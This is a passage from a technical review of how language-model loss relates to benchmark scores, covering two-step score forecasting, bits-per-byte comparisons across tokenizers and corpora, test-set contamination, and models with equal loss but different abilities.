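| Average | | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

Task loss gave the better forecast on more benchmarks, including the two with the most questions, but ordinary loss had the lower average error because task loss failed badly on the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss in general. They suspect ordinary loss did well partly because the web text resembles some of the benchmarks, which wouldn't be true of a benchmark in an unusual field.

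Forecasts from the same small models for OLMo 2 32B, which used more than 200 times their combined compute, were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa but less accurate on the ARC tests. For the 7-billion-parameter target, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12% when the small models together used 0.1% of the target's compute instead of 3.2%.

Errors in the two steps can add up or cancel. On ARC-Challenge, the loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 7.0%, the conversion from the true loss to a score was off by 7.6%, and the full forecast was off by 16.9%. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the conversion alone was off by 23.7%, but the full forecast was off by only 8.9% because the two errors had opposite signs. An accurate final forecast doesn't prove that both steps work.

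### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In the tests of Bhagia and colleagues, a program measures the model's loss on the text of each option and picks the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, so the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In their 2024 follow-up on predicting downstream capabilities, Schaeffer and colleagues treat this dependence on the wrong options as a major obstacle to forecasting multiple-choice scores.

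Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the best wrong answer 0.5%, and more training raises these to 2% and 3%. The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong. Something similar happens in real runs. Du and colleagues cite earlier work on BIG-Bench tasks in which the perplexity of the correct and incorrect options fell together and separated only near the end of training.

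Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by measuring how much probability the right option gets relative to the others. The average error of the second step alone fell from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the full forecasts got worse because the new measure barely differs between weak and strong models. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, it is 0.69 nats for a model that guesses and 0.65 for a model that scores 83%. A tiny error in the first step therefore becomes a large error in the predicted score. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the error on MMLU rose from 0.3 to 10.4 points.

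Accuracy is even harder to forecast in the usual multiple-choice format, where the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. The two OLMo targets scored at chance until about step 70,000 for the smaller model (290 billion tokens) and step 20,000 for the larger (170 billion tokens), when their scores rose quickly on all the benchmarks at once. No S-shaped curve fits that path, and the relationship between task loss and accuracy differed between the two models. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points, but only by using saved copies from the first half of the smaller model's run and the first quarter of the larger one's, so a developer would have to pay for much of the training before making the forecast.

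### Noise and saturation

Some of the scatter around these curves comes from the limited number of questions in each benchmark. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a test of n questions has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for OpenBookQA (500 questions) and 0.4 for MMLU (14,042 questions). No forecast can reliably predict scores more precisely than this.

Benchmark scores also vary as training goes on. Bhagia and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model, and found 0.16 points on HellaSwag, 0.95 on OpenBookQA and 1.86 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They propose measuring this variation beforehand to see which benchmarks will be hard to forecast. Across ten benchmarks, they report a correlation of 0.82 between the variation in task loss and the error of the second step.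 But WinoGrande has by far the highest value on both measures, and without it the correlation is only about 0.33. The variation may still be a useful warning sign, but this evidence for it is weak.

Because benchmark scores saturate, the same fall in loss can raise them by different amounts. On Bhagia and colleagues' fitted curve for HellaSwag, lowering the task loss by 0.01 bits per byte adds about 2.3 points when the model scores 62%, but only about 0.5 points when it scores 30% or 95%. Two models near the top of a benchmark can therefore have nearly the same score despite quite different losses. Scores saturate below 100% on benchmarks with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

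According to the MMLU formulas above, a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data would have a task loss of 0.45 and score about 77%. This limit depends on a loss floor estimated from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of the highest score a model could reach. Chen and colleagues' straight line has no upper limit and would eventually predict scores above 100%.

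### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that going through loss makes forecasts worse. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. With the number of tokens per parameter held at 20, they fitted accuracy to compute:

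−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. If α were 0.2 and a model scored 50%, two successive tenfold increases in compute would raise its score to 65% and then 76%, while three successive tenfold cuts from 50% would lower it to 33%, 18% and 6%. These scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

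Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 2.0 points on average. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on the science test SciQ, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. They then compared direct and two-step methods on their own models:

| Method | Average error relative to the true score | Average error in points |
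|---|---|---|
| Compute to score, the formula above | 1.96% | 1.5 |
| Compute to score, a curve with a bend | 2.71% | 2.0 |
| Compute to loss to score, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 |
| Compute to loss to score, S-shaped curve | 6.35% | 4.7 |

They attribute the two-step method's failure to compounding errors. Its central assumption held, since loss tracked accuracy very well in their data (R² above 0.95), as did other candidates for the middle step. But a close fit among existing models doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a larger one.

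These results contradict the two earlier studies. Chen and colleagues found direct forecasts much worse than two-step ones. They tried a formula almost identical to Krajewski and colleagues', but its predictions were unstable on HumanEval and TriviaQA. When Bhagia and colleagues merged their two steps into one formula, the average error exceeded 30 points. The results probably differ because the studies had different numbers of finished runs. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants per benchmark using 48 compute budgets. Chen and colleagues had 12 models, few of which scored above chance on the harder tests, and Bhagia and colleagues fitted seven constants to 16 models. Two-step prediction seems most useful when finished runs are scarce.

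A formula that predicts benchmark scores directly from compute also applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. If a developer finds a better optimizer, the next model will reach a lower loss with the same compute, as happened many times in the NanoGPT speedrun. The old formula would predict the same score for both models, while loss would at least reflect the improvement. Outsiders also have to rely on loss when a company publishes losses without compute figures.

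*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment sometimes altered the trend completely. This figure is compatible with the good forecasts above, because the successful studies chose which data to count. Gadre and colleagues kept 17 of 46 tasks, Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of their main results as too noisy, and both Chen and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues discarded models too close to chance. These choices are reasonable when fitting a curve, but they mean that the published errors describe benchmarks already known to give predictable results, and a new benchmark may not.

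### From a family of models to a pair

Even a correlation of −0.99 between loss and score leaves a lot open about any two models. Imagine a family whose losses run evenly from 3.0 down to 2.0 while scores on a benchmark climb from 30% to 80%. Each model's score lands about 2 points above or below the line at random. The correlation is −0.99, and the chart looks almost perfect. If scores deviate from the line in a bell-shaped pattern, these are the odds for two models from that family:

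| Gap in loss | Expected gap in score | Chance that the model with lower loss scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 point | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 81% |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 96% |

The correlation is so strong because losses vary so widely within the family. Among models with losses between 2.0 and 2.1, the same scatter would give a correlation of only about −0.6. Du and colleagues' figures come from models that ranged from barely trained to fully trained, while a developer choosing between two recipes is usually comparing finished models with similar losses.

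The scatter could come from noise in the benchmark, real differences between the models, or both. If it is only noise, a longer test would remove it and the model with the lower loss would win more often. Any real differences would remain. A single chart can't separate the two, but training each model several times and testing it on more questions could. Bhagia and colleagues' letter-format results look like a real difference, since their 7- and 13-billion-parameter models followed separate curves across many saved copies.

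## Comparing loss across different data and tokenizers

The curves that link loss to benchmark scores come from models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. But most comparisons people care about involve models whose developers mixed their own training data and usually built their own tokenizers. Changing either can raise or lower the loss without making the model better or worse at anything. Measuring loss per byte of text removes most of the tokenizer's effect, but no change of units removes the effect of the data, so a fair comparison needs a test text that none of the models trained on. Even then, the ranking can depend on which text is used.

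### Easier text, lower loss

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora, using the same tokenizer and training recipe. They fitted a scaling law to each corpus to estimate its loss floor. They also estimated the floor that models trained on each corpus would reach on the correct answers of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. All losses are in nats per token.

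| Training text | Floor on that text | Floor on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama (a broad mixture) | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| SmolLM Corpus (educational text and some code) | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder (source code) | 0.85 | 2.48 |

Code has the lowest loss floor because much of it is repetitive and follows strict syntax. Ranking the six by training loss would put the code models first, even though they are the worst at predicting how an everyday scene continues. By the fitted formula, a 20-million-parameter model trained on code with 2 × 10¹⁷ operations has a loss of about 2.0, which is lower than a model of any size could reach on FineWeb.

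The same problem arises within one developer's series whenever the data mixture changes. Removing messy web pages or adding more code lowers the training loss immediately, because the new mixture is easier to predict. The change may also improve the model, but the drop in training loss isn't evidence that it did.

### From tokens to bytes

A byte is eight bits of storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. *Byte Language Models* and most other recent work convert a loss in nats per token as follows:

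bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose two models read the same passage of 17,100 bytes. One uses a tokenizer with longer tokens than the other.

| | Longer tokens | Shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Tokens in the passage | 3,800 | 4,500 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Loss on the whole passage (nats) | 7,600 | 8,100 |
| Bits per byte | 0.64 | 0.68 |

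The model with shorter tokens has the lower loss per token, but it predicts the passage worse and would need about 7% more bits to encode it. Each of its predictions covers less text, so each is easier, but it has to make 700 more of them. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias in per-token perplexity against tokenizers that cut a text into fewer pieces. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text avoids this bias because that number is the same for every model.

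The conversion requires the bytes per token on the test text itself. Average token length differs greatly between English prose, Python and Hindi, so a typical figure can mislead. If the longer-token model's true ratio on this passage were 4.2 instead of 4.5, its result would be 0.69 bits per byte and the ranking would reverse. A published loss per token and a guessed ratio therefore can't settle a comparison this close. For the same reason, a change of tokenizer partway through a series, as with OpenAI's, raises doubts about raw loss figures. For models that share a tokenizer, the conversion divides every loss by the same number, so *Predictable Scale* (2025) uses token loss alone within a family and converts only between families.

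### The tokenizer's head start

Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although papers often call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. A model that reads raw bytes spreads its probability evenly over 256 values and starts at 8 bits per byte, while one that uses GPT-2's tokenizer starts at about 3.9. The difference comes entirely from the tokenizer. Its designers built the vocabulary from strings that are common in real text, so an even spread over the vocabulary already favors ordinary writing over random bytes.

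This head start varies with the tokenizer. On English web text, it is largest for vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens. *SuperBPE* (2025) introduced a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. At a vocabulary size of 200,000, an untrained model using this tokenizer starts with a loss 0.88 bits per byte lower than one using a standard tokenizer.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can combine three properties that people might want: giving its best score only to the true probabilities, giving equal scores to models that make identical predictions, and tying all untrained models. Bits per byte doesn't tie untrained models, which seems acceptable when the question is which model, together with its tokenizer, predicts a text better. Perfect models would all reach the text's entropy per byte, whatever their tokenizers, so the differences between untrained models' scores should also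 matter less as models improve.

Bits per byte only weakly predicted benchmark scores in a set of models that differed in their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined existing models that shared a 24-layer architecture and had been trained on the same documents with 85 tokenizers. They measured each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks and compared it with the model's score. The correlations were −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 on HumanEval, −0.22 on the programming test MBPP and +0.02 on the grammar test BLiMP, whereas a strong link would be close to −1. Noise explains part of the weakness, since the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs.

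Bits per byte can also differ between models for reasons that don't affect accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, the loss on the correct answer is the sum of the loss on giving any of the listed options and the loss on choosing the right one among them. Only the second part affects accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both parts for 49 released models on four benchmarks in two formats. When the tokenizer changed, most of the difference in bits per byte came from the first part, in every combination of model set, benchmark and format. *SuperBPE* reports a milder mismatch, in which close results ranked differently by bits per byte than on benchmarks.

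Another measure divides each token's probability by how common that token is, to correct for vocabulary size. Its supporters reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their runs. Those runs ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. In the same runs, the largest vocabulary, about 96,000 tokens, always scored best on bits per character, while vocabularies of 10,000 to 48,000 tokens scored best on the other measure.

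### Translating one loss into another

A loss on one corpus can still help to predict a loss on another if someone has measured how the two are related. Brandfonbrener and colleagues paired models of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens from different corpora. The losses in each pair followed what they call a shifted power law:

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

Here L₀ and L₁ are the two models' losses, each on its own training text, and E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors for those texts. K and κ are constants fitted to each pair of corpora. K measures how large the excess loss on one text is relative to the other, and κ measures whether it shrinks faster or slower than the other as compute grows. Across all pairs, κ lay between 0.88 and 1.13 and K between 0.55 and 1.72.

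From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10. If a model has a loss of 2.47 on FineWeb-Edu, which is 0.50 above the floor, the formula predicts a loss of 1.14 for a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of code. Increasing model size and training tokens enough to lower the FineWeb-Edu loss to 2.22 would lower the code loss to 0.99. The same increase in scale therefore lowers the web loss by 0.25 nats but the code loss by only 0.16, so a gap of 0.1 nats between two code models reflects a larger difference in scale than the same gap between two web models.

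The models used for these fits were trained with at most 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations. To test the law at a larger scale, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained one model of 3.3 billion parameters on each corpus with 10²¹ operations, about 20 times as many, and the predictions remained accurate. Given a full set of runs on one corpus, they needed only eight runs on a new corpus to translate the old scaling law into a new one. The translated law fit all 88 runs on the new corpus almost as well as a law fitted to them directly (R² within about 0.002). A law fitted to the eight runs alone did worse, with an R² of only 0.45 on one corpus.

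The floors E₀ and E₁ are the weak point, as in any scaling law. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that bad estimates of them cause most of the failures, and expect that they would also be the cause if the law breaks down beyond the 20-fold range. They also used one recipe and short contexts of 512 tokens.

A similar law relates a model's training loss to its loss on other text. As a model trained on ordinary web pages reaches lower web loss, its loss on code improves less and less. On benchmark answers the pattern is often the reverse. With the constants for ARC-Easy, lowering the FineWeb-Edu loss from 2.47 to 2.22 lowers the loss on the answers by 0.81 nats. Lowering it by another 0.125 lowers the answer loss by a further 0.63 nats, which is a larger reduction per nat of training loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for such tests is in rare parts of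 the corpus, which models fit late.

They also plotted accuracy against two kinds of loss. Models from all six corpora fell on roughly one curve when plotted by their loss on the benchmark's correct answers, but each corpus had its own curve when plotted by training loss. So we can't infer a model's accuracy from its training loss without knowing what it trained on.

### What moves the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which design choices affect this relation. They collected over 6,000 model checkpoints and plotted each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another. Checkpoints from the same setup fell along a line. They then changed one design choice at a time, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old line or a new one.

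Changing the training corpus moved the line a lot, although the Pile and a deduplicated version of it gave the same line. Changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Two versions of GPT-2's tokenizer that differ in how they mark the beginning and end of a text gave visibly different lines, which the paper says had not been reported before. Some of the tokenizer effect may come only from measuring loss per token.

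Other changes had very little effect on the line. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens, but with the same data and tokenizer the two gave nearly the same line. The number and width of layers, the learning rate and its schedule, and the training context length (from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens) made no meaningful difference. A better architecture can still reach a lower loss with the same compute, but it doesn't change the loss on a test that goes with a given loss on ordinary text.

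This result supports using loss to compare recipes on fixed data. If a new optimizer lowers the held-out loss, the loss on benchmark answers should fall by about as much as if the old optimizer had reached the same held-out loss with more compute. The result doesn't support using loss to compare datasets. The team also trained only small models, with at most 420 million parameters, and argued that larger ones would behave the same way because the results were consistent within that range.

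### Data that match the test

If the test scores that accompany a given loss depend on the training data, a developer can choose the data to suit particular tests. A team at Apple did this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They compared 10 million web documents with the practice questions of ten benchmarks, ranked each document by its similarity to the closest question, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth. They then used the classifier to select the highest-scoring tenth of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

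"Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks" tests a data filter that also changes how easy the text is to predict, so training loss could not show whether the filter worked. The paper instead measures bits per byte on the benchmarks and converts that into accuracy. Across more than 500 models, training on the filtered data matched the accuracy of the best existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute, and that of unfiltered data with 4.7 times less.

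They also filtered for one benchmark at a time. The table gives the accuracy of three models, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Data selected to match | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% | 25.3% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% |

These three models were the same size and trained on the same amount of text from the same corpus, but one scored barely above chance on MMLU, so no single loss figure could describe all three. Selecting data for all ten benchmarks at once gave a more balanced model, but not one that was better on every benchmark. On 39 other benchmarks, a larger run of this kind averaged 44.2%, while a run on data from an existing general-purpose filter averaged 46.3%.

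In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) couldn't rank their models by loss because the training corpus varied. They took a published model recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to a heavily filtered scrape of the whole web. Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks. This made the results noisier, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

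At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave the same gain as 12.0 times more compute, and better model recipes gave the same gain as 3.7 times more. The two gains hardly depended on each other, since adding an effect for the data and an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they are independent, together they give the same gain as about 44 times more compute.

It is doubtful how far the 12.0 applies beyond this experiment. Patel and Han say that careful filtering probably helps small models most, since large ones have room to learn from poor text as well. This fits the Apple team's results, in which the best filter kept 3% of the corpus at 10²⁰ operations and 30% at 10²³. The choice of benchmarks may also have favored data over recipes. People who build corpora usually test their filters on standard question-answering benchmarks much like those in OLMES, so some of the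 gain could be a better match to the tests. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design has gone into making very large runs possible, and an experiment with small models does not measure that benefit.

### Released models on the same text

Anyone can run models with downloadable weights on a text of their choice and compare their bits per byte or bits per character. The two measures are nearly the same for English, but in many other scripts a character takes two or three bytes. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 base models from many developers. They measured bits per character on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using a context of 1,900 tokens for every model, and scored the models on 12 benchmarks. The correlation between average benchmark score and average bits per character was −0.93,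 and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of about 3 points.

So a loss measured this way can be informative even across tokenizers and training mixes, but the test text has to suit the benchmarks. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired mathematics benchmarks with web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with code. On MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks.

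Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, repeated the exercise with 80 base models and 14 kinds of text published in July 2026. Models that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between compressed size and score. Part of this correlation comes from model size, because larger models do better on both. A formula based on parameter count alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression. Models of similar size often rank differently on different kinds of text. The table converts their results for two models with about 8 billion parameters into bits per byte.

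| Test text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.641 | 0.689 |
| English fiction | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.509 | 0.492 |
| C++ code | 0.315 | 0.290 |
| Average of all 14 kinds | 0.543 | 0.544 |

The averages are nearly equal, but Llama is 7% better on news and Qwen is 8% better on C++. *Information Capacity* (2025) likewise found that the ranking of model series varied across five test sets. Document length also matters. On scientific papers, RWKV7 (a recurrent model that, like Mamba, keeps a running summary) was slightly ahead of Qwen3 8B between 1 and 2 kilobytes into a document, but 0.03 bits per byte behind between 16 and 32 kilobytes in.

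Magic, a company that builds coding models, compared much larger models in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026). The comparisons include three open-weight rivals: Moonshot's Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The figures are Magic's own, on test sets it put together to show off its training recipe.

| Test text (bits per byte) | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Magic's largest run |
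|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.205 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.194 |
| Recent research papers | 0.421 | 0.415 | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| Worked solutions to private math problems | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0.619 | 0.587 |

Kimi K2 has a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Flash on private code and a higher loss on research papers. The 0.001 gap on code is too small to mean much, but Kimi K2's loss is also lower on the worked solutions, by 0.015, so the order does seem to depend on the text. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, wrote those solutions, which could make them easier for Kimi K2 to predict.

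Magic also converts the loss gaps into compute, using the scaling law of its own recipe. By that measure, its recipe needs 47 times less compute than Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the same loss on private code, 35 times less on research papers and 15 times less on the worked solutions. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger model in the DeepSeek series, it needs 48, 45 and 127 times less, respectively. A claim about how much more efficient one recipe is than another is therefore incomplete without the test text.

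### Test text in the training data

All of these comparisons assume that the test text wasn't in the models' training data. If a model has memorized some of it, the measured loss is too low, and even a small leak matters. Suppose a model's loss on unseen text is 2.00 nats per token and it has memorized 1% of the test set perfectly. Its measured loss is 1.98. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, achieving that reduction without memorization would take about 2.2 times the compute at Chinchilla's scale. The bias also differs between models, because a model trained on more text is more likely to have had the test set in its training data, and a larger model memorizes more of its training data.

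Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders test models on text that is too new to be in it. Huang and colleagues used the latest web pages, code and papers available at the time, and Tan and colleagues plan to collect new text regularly. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this precaution can fail. A page published in July may repeat text that appeared elsewhere in March, and a developer's stated cutoff date may be wrong. A public test set also becomes less reliable over time, as new models are trained on it.

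Private text avoids only some of this leakage. Company codebases usually contain copies of open-source libraries, which every code model has seen, so Magic removed these from its test set. It also removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its own training data or was too similar overall. Magic couldn't check for overlap with Kimi's or DeepSeek's training data, which it has no access to, so any remaining leak should favor those models. Magic also prepared its test sets with a different parser from the one it used for its training data. Parsers extract plain text from web pages and PDF files, and each leaves its own quirks, such as where it breaks lines, that a model can learn.

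Searching for shared strings misses paraphrases. For that reason, the Apple team didn't try to remove benchmark questions from one of its two corpora, which included 1.9 trillion tokens of web text rewritten by a language model. The team did remove them from the other corpus, which made little difference to the average score (62.3% with the cleaning and 62.5% without). But that check covered only benchmark questions, which are a tiny part of a web corpus. A held-out set drawn from ordinary web pages is more likely to overlap with the training data, because popular pages have many near-copies.

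Leaked benchmark questions raise a model's score without changing its loss on other text, so comparing the two can reveal leaks. Huang and colleagues found that three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression of mathematics papers predicted. To find out why, they checked the least likely tokens in each benchmark question. A model usually assigns low probability to a few tokens in a question it has never seen. The Qwen models had unusually few such tokens in the practice questions of GSM8K and in both the practice and test questions of MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that these questions had been in their training data. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics.

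## Models with equal loss but different abilities

Two models can train on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, reach the same loss on the same held-out text, and still differ in ability. Loss is an average, so the two models can make their errors on different tokens. Loss also depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so two models that predict every token identically can still have different internal representations and respond differently to further training. These differences are usually small among models of similar design, but they can be very large when the architecture or training objective differs.

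### Same predictions, different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models whose loss was almost at the minimum possible. They used artificial text so that they could calculate that minimum exactly. They generated one corpus from a random grammar, one from a hidden Markov model (where each token depends on a hidden state that changes along the text), and one from Meta's language model OPT. The models learned to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

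To measure what each model had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal values, a method called linear probing. On the grammar corpus, for example, the classifier had to identify a symbol in a sentence's parse tree. Among models with almost the same loss, the larger ones scored higher on these probes, by 6.9% on the grammar text, 4.5% on the Markov text and 2.0% on the OPT text. Probe accuracy also kept rising with extra training after the loss had stopped falling.

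The training algorithm mattered too. The table shows results on the grammar text, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196. The second model has the same architecture as the first, but was trained with an extra objective designed to make the probes perform worse without raising the loss. The third is a hypothetical model whose internal values are just the correct probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Probe task A | Probe task B |
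|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt the probes | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct probabilities only | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model with perfect loss did worst, so a normally trained transformer represents something about the grammar that a linear classifier can't recover from the correct probabilities alone.

### Flat regions of the loss surface

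Liu and colleagues explain these differences by which parameters training reaches. Near the lowest achievable loss, many parameter settings give the same loss, and they picture these settings as a connected valley. The parameters keep moving after they reach the bottom of the valley, because text is partly unpredictable and each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. They prove that this noise is strongest in the directions where the loss surface curves most steeply. Over many steps, the parameters drift along the valley toward places where it is wide and flat.

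The trace of the Hessian measures flatness by adding up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a lower trace means a flatter valley. In one comparison, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7% on a probe, while the model with the harmful objective had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. Flatness could also explain the effect of model size. A large network can reproduce any smaller one by duplicating the smaller one's parts, so the large network's valley includes the smaller one's and may also have flatter places.

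Flatness doesn't obviously imply useful representations, so they also analyzed a toy language of matching brackets. A model can fill in a missing bracket by counting how many are open or by memorizing sentences using random features. Both methods give a perfect loss, but the flattest solution is provably the one that counts, which also works on new bracket strings.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training models to the lowest possible loss on real text takes too much computation to be practical. Far above that minimum, models with equal loss may differ little in ability. Du and colleagues found similar scores at equal loss for models between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The flatness explanation does fit the models that Yano and colleagues trained with a constant learning rate, which did better after fine-tuning despite a higher loss.

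### Chemical language models

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested both loss and flatness on models of molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols (ethanol is CCO), and a model can learn to fill in hidden symbols as it does in ordinary text. They trained models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on up to 42.4 billion tokens. Validation loss closely followed a scaling law of the Chinchilla form.

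They then fine-tuned the models on 36 tasks that involved predicting molecular properties, such as toxicity, solubility and quantum-mechanical energies. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' pretraining loss and their error on the task. A value of 1 means lower loss always went with lower error, and −1 means it always went with higher error.

| What varied | Models compared | Range of correlations after fine-tuning | Tasks with a negative correlation after fine-tuning | Tasks with a negative correlation under linear probing |
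|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 | 0.32 to 1.00 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | −0.90 to 1.00 | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Training steps within one run | 17 saved copies | −0.77 to 0.87 | 26 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Lower loss was a good sign of better performance when it came from a larger model. When it came from training the same model for longer, performance on most tasks stayed level or got slightly worse. Average performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data, although the validation loss kept falling through all four passes. Within this single run, the correlation also differed between tasks, at 0.87 for predicting heat capacity and −0.77 for Tox21, a set of toxicity tests.

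These correlations are uncertain because each covers only five models. A random ordering of five models gives a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time, so one or two of 36 tasks would reach it by chance. Rank correlations also ignore the size of a change, so small fluctuations in a score that has leveled off can produce a strongly negative value. Still, the difference between a row with no negative correlations and one with 26 is large. Sagawa and Kojima looked for an explanation in the size of each task's dataset, the length of its molecules and the distribution of its answers, but found no clear pattern.

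Flatness predicted the results no better than loss did. The trace of the Hessian fell steadily throughout pretraining, along with the loss, while performance on the tasks leveled off or declined. A developer therefore can't simply replace loss with flatness when choosing which saved copy of a model to use, though this doesn't directly test Liu and colleagues' claim, which concerns models with equal loss. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate models on a small sample of the target task.

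### Ten architectures

The models in those experiments varied in size and training but were nearly all transformers. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, training more than 100 models on the same English web text with the same tokenizer. They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. Five of the models had a loss of 1.61 or 1.62.

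| Design | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.7 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel Transformer (shortens the input between layers) | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
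| MLP-Mixer (mixes input positions without attention) | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The MLP-Mixer scored about 20 points lower than the plain transformer on SuperGLUE. A plain transformer with 16 million parameters and a loss of 2.47 scored 56.9, almost as high as the MLP-Mixer, and beat it on the other two tests. Even within the MLP-Mixer family, the 739-million-parameter version had a lower loss than the 233-million-parameter version (1.73 versus 1.90) but scored lower on SuperGLUE (47.8 versus 58.1).

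SuperGLUE tasks often require a model to relate one part of the input to another, such as a question to a passage. Attention does this directly, because each token can use information from any other token, depending on what both contain. Tay's team suggests that convolutions, which combine neighboring tokens, are poorly suited to these tasks even when they predict text well.

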